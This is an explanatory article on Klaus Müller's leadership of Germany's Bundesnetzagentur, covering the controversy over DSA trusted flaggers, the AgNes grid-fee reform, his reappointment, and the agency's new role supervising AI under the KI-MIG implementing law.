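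The Bundesnetzagentur is only partly responsible for checking whether large platforms obey the DSA, although *Klaus Müller soll die Bundesnetzagentur bis 2032 führen* (Jendrischik, 2026) describes this as its task. The European Commission has the main responsibility for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many others have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority supervises them. If a German user complains about one of these, Müller's agency usually has to pass the case on.

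The agency can also approve "trusted flaggers", organisations with experience in recognising illegal content. Platforms must prioritise their reports and decide on them without undue delay. A trusted flagger cannot delete content or order a platform to do so. It must be independent of the platforms, work carefully and objectively, and publish an annual summary of its reports. The agency can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate or poorly supported reports.

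On 1 October 2024 the agency approved its first trusted flagger, REspect!, a reporting centre run by the youth foundation of Baden-Württemberg. Anyone who sees hate speech online can report it to the centre, whose staff check whether it might be illegal. Müller said that platforms had to react immediately to reports from trusted flaggers, and that "illegal content, hate and fake news" could now disappear quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles.

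This wording caused much of the criticism that followed. Hateful opinions and false statements are often legal in Germany, and the DSA does not require platforms to remove legal content. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung claimed in the headline of an article by Fatina Keilani on 8 October, listed among the references of the encyclopaedia entry *Federal Network Agency*, that trusted flaggers were searching the internet for unwelcome opinions on the German government's behalf. Wolfgang Kubicki, deputy leader of the liberal FDP, which was then governing with the Greens, accused the agency of censorship. Critics pointed out that REspect! received public money and that a Green led the authority that had approved the organisation.

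The agency replied that trusted flaggers report only content they consider illegal, that the platforms decide what to do with it, and that the courts make the final decision. It also corrected its announcement to make clear that Müller had meant illegal hate and illegal fake news.

The reply answers the charge that REspect! can censor anyone, but the critics were right about the announcement. The head of the supervising authority had described the law as broader than it is, on a subject where people are quick to suspect the state. The critics' worry about public money also has some basis in the DSA, which requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments. A platform that receives a priority report may also find it easier to delete a borderline post than to examine it. The post's author can complain to the platform, turn to an out-of-court dispute body or sue,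 but only after the platform has deleted the post.

### Grid fees and a second term

Müller's largest current energy project is a new system for electricity grid fees, known as AgNes, which the agency has to create because of the EU ruling of 2021. Households now pay for the grid mainly by the kilowatt-hour. A family with solar panels buys less electricity and so pays less, though it needs the same connection as its neighbours when the panels produce no power. Jendrischik reports that from 2029 households without panels are to pay slightly less, while those with panels pay a higher basic charge. Müller told the news site t-online in August 2026 that the costs should fall fairly "on all shoulders". n-tv's *Verbände laufen Sturm gegen geplanten Solaraufschlag* (2026) reports that eleven associations want the agency to drop the extra charge for owners of larger solar systems, which they fear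 will slow the growth of solar power. The agency has already softened its plans for storage, and in November it announced more changes, according to *Bundesnetzagentur plant weitere Änderungen in der finalen AgNes-Festlegung* (2026). The VKU, the association of municipal utilities, whose members own many of the local grids, has complained of disappointing decisions for its industry. It has long argued that the agency allows grid operators too little profit to pay for expanding the grids.

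Müller's first term ends in February 2027, almost two years after the Greens went into opposition to a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD. For a while, people in the industry saw Ingbert Liebing, the VKU's managing director and a CDU member, as a possible successor, but he withdrew. In September 2025 the coalition parties had nominated nine of the Bundestag's 16 members on the Advisory Board, and the far-right AfD four, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Beirats bei der Bundesnetzagentur* (2025). Whether Müller stayed did not depend on Green votes.

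On 23 November 2026 the Board proposed that Müller stay until February 2032. Its chairman, Mark Helfrich (CDU), called Müller's competence undisputed and praised his willingness to take on politically difficult subjects, Jendrischik and taz reported. Helfrich had also said that the Board agreed its vote with the federal government in advance, and that the ministries for economics, transport and digital affairs, all led by the CDU, particularly wanted Müller to continue. Kerstin Andreae, who heads the energy industry association BDEW, praised his experience and his willingness to discuss things.

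It probably helped that Müller had got on with the new government. He defended a controversial plan by Katherina Reiche, the CDU economics minister, to subsidise new gas power stations. In March 2026 he also backed her proposal to change how renewable power plants connect to the grid (Table.Media, *Grid connections*, 2026). His support for Reiche's gas plants is not much of a change, since he had also defended gas power and LNG terminals under Habeck, when supply was at stake. Some Greens might still see his positions as giving in to the minister.

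taz called the cabinet's approval a formality and expected it within weeks. As of early December 2026 there was no public report that the cabinet had given it. If it does, Müller will be in charge when the new grid fees take effect in 2029, and will also lead the agency through its first years as Germany's main AI supervisor.

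## How AI supervision came to the Bundesnetzagentur

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI as a product that has to meet certain requirements, much as other EU laws regulate toys or lifts. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a generated image. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT, have separate duties. Market surveillance authorities are the public bodies that check AI systems on the market and act against those that break the rules. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and Germany was almost a year late.

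By then the EU had changed the AI Act's timetable through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, two days before the German law. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, sets out the new dates for high-risk systems and for marking AI-generated content.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 |
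| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

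Müller's agency therefore started with the bans and the transparency duties, while the largest part of its work was still 16 months away. The Omnibus also added bans on using AI to make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had asked for more time because many of the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet. Ralf Wintergerst, president of Bitkom, still complained that key transparency guidelines had appeared so late that companies had no real time to prepare, despite the two-year transition period.

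### From a missed deadline to a law

The agency began preparing before it had a legal mandate. On 3 July 2025 the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented the agency's AI Service Desk at a conference in Frankfurt. The desk offers information, advice on training and an online questionnaire that companies can use to check whether their system falls under the AI Act and how risky it is. The agency still described its role cautiously, as one it was "currently set to play" (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). It also ran a simulated regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems, with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner.

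In a draft of 11 September 2025, Wildberger's digital ministry (BMDS, 2025) already made the agency the market surveillance authority wherever the law did not name another one. The federal government gave its reasons in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the bill it sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 13 February 2026. It had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly created by a treaty with the states, but thought this would take too long to meet the EU's deadline, although that deadline had passed six months before it sent the bill. It had also considered leaving everything to the states, but feared that they would apply the rules differently.

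The agency's main rival for the role was the federal data protection commissioner. In the most sensitive fields, including policing, border control and the courts, the AI Act requires a completely independent supervisor, and data protection authorities are already independent. The government objected that they concentrate on basic rights and have no experience of regulating products. It also argued that dividing supervision would leave companies unsure whom to ask, produce conflicting interpretations and make authorities compete for scarce AI specialists. The point about experience has some merit, because most of the AI Act is product law. The other arguments also apply to the government's own scheme, which divides supervision among the agency, the financial regulator BaFin, existing product authorities and the 16 states.

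The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March 2026, and its digital committee heard ten experts three days later. Müller was one of them, as were data protection commissioner Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, whom the government had passed over, and Miika Blinn of the vzbv, Müller's former organisation. Two other experts came from organisations that work with AI companies. Kilian (2026), for the industry association KI Bundesverband, warned in his written statement that many European technology companies were very unsure how to apply the rules. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) asked for ambitious sandboxes and more advice for small companies and public bodies.

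On 10 June the committee approved an amended bill with the votes of CDU/CSU and SPD. The Greens, Müller's own party, and the AfD voted against it, and the Left abstained. According to the committee's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Greens objected that the government had acted far too late and had largely ignored the experts. They also found supervision too weak and saw a lack of resources, clear responsibilities and truly independent control.

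They did not want to reduce the role of Müller's agency, and in their own 21-point resolution they first demanded enough staff and money for it. They also wanted deadlines for handling complaints, regular reports on patterns in those complaints, an independent advisory board, and an end to AI-based biometric identification in public places. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the resolution down. The AfD opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, calling the new structure a bureaucratic monster.

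The coalition did make some changes. It gave the agency's new coordination centre the right to offer training and guidance on its own initiative, and it added a committee in which federal and state authorities can agree on how to interpret the rules. It also asked the agency to develop measures of how good its advice is. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported on 12 June that the law had passed. According to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026), the Bundesrat approved it in July after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed. The law took effect on 29 July.

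### What the agency may do

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), known as the KI-MIG, makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default market surveillance authority, Germany's contact point for the EU and the central office for complaints. The agency lists AI in staff management, education and critical infrastructure among the areas it now supervises itself (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

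Other authorities supervise AI in the fields they already oversee. BaFin supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. The authorities that already check medical devices or toys also check the AI in them, and the states supervise the media's use of AI in journalism and advertising. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and the Omnibus extended its supervision to some systems built on those models and to AI in very large online platforms. Müller's agency therefore has little direct say over how OpenAI or Google develop their models. It deals mostly with the companies that build AI into other products or use it on people in Germany.

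Inspectors have the usual powers of product supervision. They can demand documents, enter business premises and order a company to fix or withdraw a system. They can also carry out inspections remotely through a programming interface. This interface resembles the one for authorities that the vzbv wanted in 2019, although the KI-MIG does not provide for constant monitoring.

The AI Act sets fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to 15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for lesser breaches, such as failing to give inspectors requested information. No authority can fine a public body.

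The coordination and competence centre, known as KoKIVO, provides expertise to the other authorities on request and tries to get them to interpret the law the same way. It resembles the competence centre that Martini and the Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019. KoKIVO cannot overrule BaFin or a state authority, and its guidance is not binding.

The agency must also run at least one sandbox. Small companies, start-ups, research institutes, universities and university spin-offs get priority. A company can also test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a sandbox if the responsible authority approves its plan. The plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, so an understaffed authority could approve tests without reviewing them.

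### The independent chamber

The KI-MIG creates a three-person chamber inside the agency for the sensitive fields. Müller chairs it as president, and the agency's two vice presidents are the other members. They decide by majority, and Müller's vote decides ties. Nobody may give the chamber instructions, and agency staff who work for it answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027.

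The digital ministry supervises Müller in the agency's ordinary AI work, but as chairman of the chamber he answers to no minister. The Left doubted that this arrangement was independent enough for EU law. In a Science Media Center briefing, the law professor Philipp Hacker argued that the AI Act assigns these fields to the data protection authorities and that the chamber may therefore be unlawful.

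The government reads the Act as allowing a state to choose another authority if it meets the same conditions of independence. If that is right, Hacker's objection depends on whether the chamber meets them. The ban on instructions helps, but the chamber relies on the agency's staff and money, and its members need the government's goodwill in the rest of their work. During the chamber's first months, Müller himself was waiting for the cabinet to approve his second term. That is the kind of dependence the rules on independence should prevent, although it does not show that anyone has influenced him.

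The chamber will also supervise less police use of AI than its remit suggests, because the states supervise AI that their own authorities use, and most German police forces belong to the states. It will mainly oversee federal bodies and companies that sell such systems.

### Three complaints

Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about a breach of the AI Act, but who deals with the complaint depends on who uses the system.

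Suppose a private company's software rejects a job applicant, and she suspects that it ranks women lower. Müller used almost the same example in 2017. The agency would handle her complaint because the KI-MIG names no special authority for recruitment. If the complaint also concerned data protection or another basic right, the agency would also forward it to the authority responsible for that right. But the National Law Review lists employment among the areas where the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the agency could act if the tool used a banned practice, such as trying to read applicants' emotions from a video interview, but it could not demand that the company meet the Act's standards for training data.

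The applicant may also want an explanation of the decision. The AI Act gives people a right to one when certain high-risk systems affect them, and the KI-MIG allows fines if the company does not comply. It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. White & Case notes that the postponement covers only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the right is in a different chapter. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

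A customer whose bank refuses him a loan because of an AI-based score can also complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward the complaint to BaFin and tell him it has done so. If BaFin orders the bank to change the system, the bank must comply even while it appeals. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise a mortgage broker who used the same software, because the Bundestag left brokers out of the rule for financial firms. Credit bureaus that sell scores to banks are not on the list of financial firms either, so the agency would probably be responsible for their software too, if it counts as AI. A single refused loan could therefore involve both BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur, as well as the data protection authority.

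In the third case, a welfare office run by one of the states uses AI to pick out benefit claims for a fraud check. The agency forwards the complaint to the authority the state has named, although the state may delegate the task to the Bundesnetzagentur. The supervisor normally has to let the office's superiors respond before it acts. It can order changes but cannot impose a fine.

Federal tax offices have even more protection, because the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can act against them. If the agency and the ministry cannot agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then be judging its own tax administration.

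### Müller's statements on AI

As president, Müller has talked about AI mainly as an opportunity that needs clear rules. When the service desk opened in July 2025, he said the agency wanted to "put the spotlight on the potential of artificial intelligence" and offer companies a reliable place to ask for help. Wildberger said on the same occasion that he wanted supervision to be friendly to business and innovation.

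Before the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, Müller accepted that more time could help with technical standards but warned that companies needed clarity about the rules, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Regulation Needs Clarity, German Agency Urges*. He thought fears of excessive bureaucracy were largely unfounded, since early assessments suggested that only a minority of systems were high-risk and most others had few or no duties beyond transparency. He encouraged European companies to build profitable industrial applications, but was less sure that a European rival to the large American language models would find a business model.

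His point about bureaucracy is fair in that only a minority of AI systems are high-risk. But that minority includes the uses that worried him in 2017, such as hiring and credit, and could still affect many people.

Müller gave basic rights more prominence when the KI-MIG took effect. He called the AI Act a milestone and said the agency would ensure security, protect basic rights and promote innovation. In the same statement he described the agency as an "enabler" for everyone who works with AI. His emphasis has shifted since his years as a consumer advocate, partly because the KI-MIG requires the agency to promote innovation as well as supervise. These statements concern AI products already in use or close to it, not catastrophic risks from much more powerful systems. The EU has given supervision of the most capable models to the AI Office.

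### Too many authorities, too few people

Critics of the law objected mainly to the number of authorities. The AfD counted six federal authorities and 16 in the states. Bundesrat committees proposed in their *Empfehlungen* (2026) that the Bundesnetzagentur carry out market surveillance for the first twelve months. The digital ministry replied in a Bundestag speech, published as the Bundesregierung's *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026). It said that it did not want a new "KI-Superbehörde" (AI super-authority), that the constitution limited how far it could centralise, and that companies would keep the supervisors they already knew.

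Industry mostly accepted this. Bitkom called the arrangement pragmatic but wanted the authorities to work together quickly and reliably. The KI Bundesverband, in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), welcomed the coordination centre because companies would at last have a clear contact. The arrangement is convenient for a bank, which already deals with BaFin, but less so for a company that sells the same software to banks, hospitals and state governments, because it may have to convince a different supervisor in each case.

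Staffing may be the more serious problem. The Bundesregierung calculated that the agency needed 43 posts for its AI work, 33.2 for specialist tasks and 9.8 for support. That is well below the 70 people on Müller's gas crisis staff in 2022, and the AI staff would have to handle complaints, inspections, advice, the sandbox and coordination for the whole country. The bill also put running costs for items such as IT and the sandbox at 6.3 million euros a year. The AfD considered this too expensive and cited a total cost to public administration of 49 million euros a year, but the states and municipalities bear about two thirds of that.

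The 43 posts were an estimate, and the government left the details to later budget negotiations. On 26 August 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. She wrote that the gap between the calculated need and the actual staff had become huge, as the agency was also taking on the EU's Data Act and rules on political advertising. Because the high-risk duties were postponed, Müller has until December 2027 to find staff, but he can hire them only if the budget funds the posts.

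Until then, many companies will deal more with other authorities. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. This is plausible, because most software that assesses people processes personal data, and the GDPR already applies in full. The KI-MIG requires the agency to involve the data protection authorities in matters that affect their work. The Greens had also wanted those authorities to issue guidelines that would bind the agency on data protection.

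The government must review the whole structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, by the end of January 2028. By then the rules for recruitment tools and credit scores will have applied for only about eight weeks. A fuller review, due by July 2029, must consider the views of consumer organisations and companies, and whether the authorities think they have enough staff.
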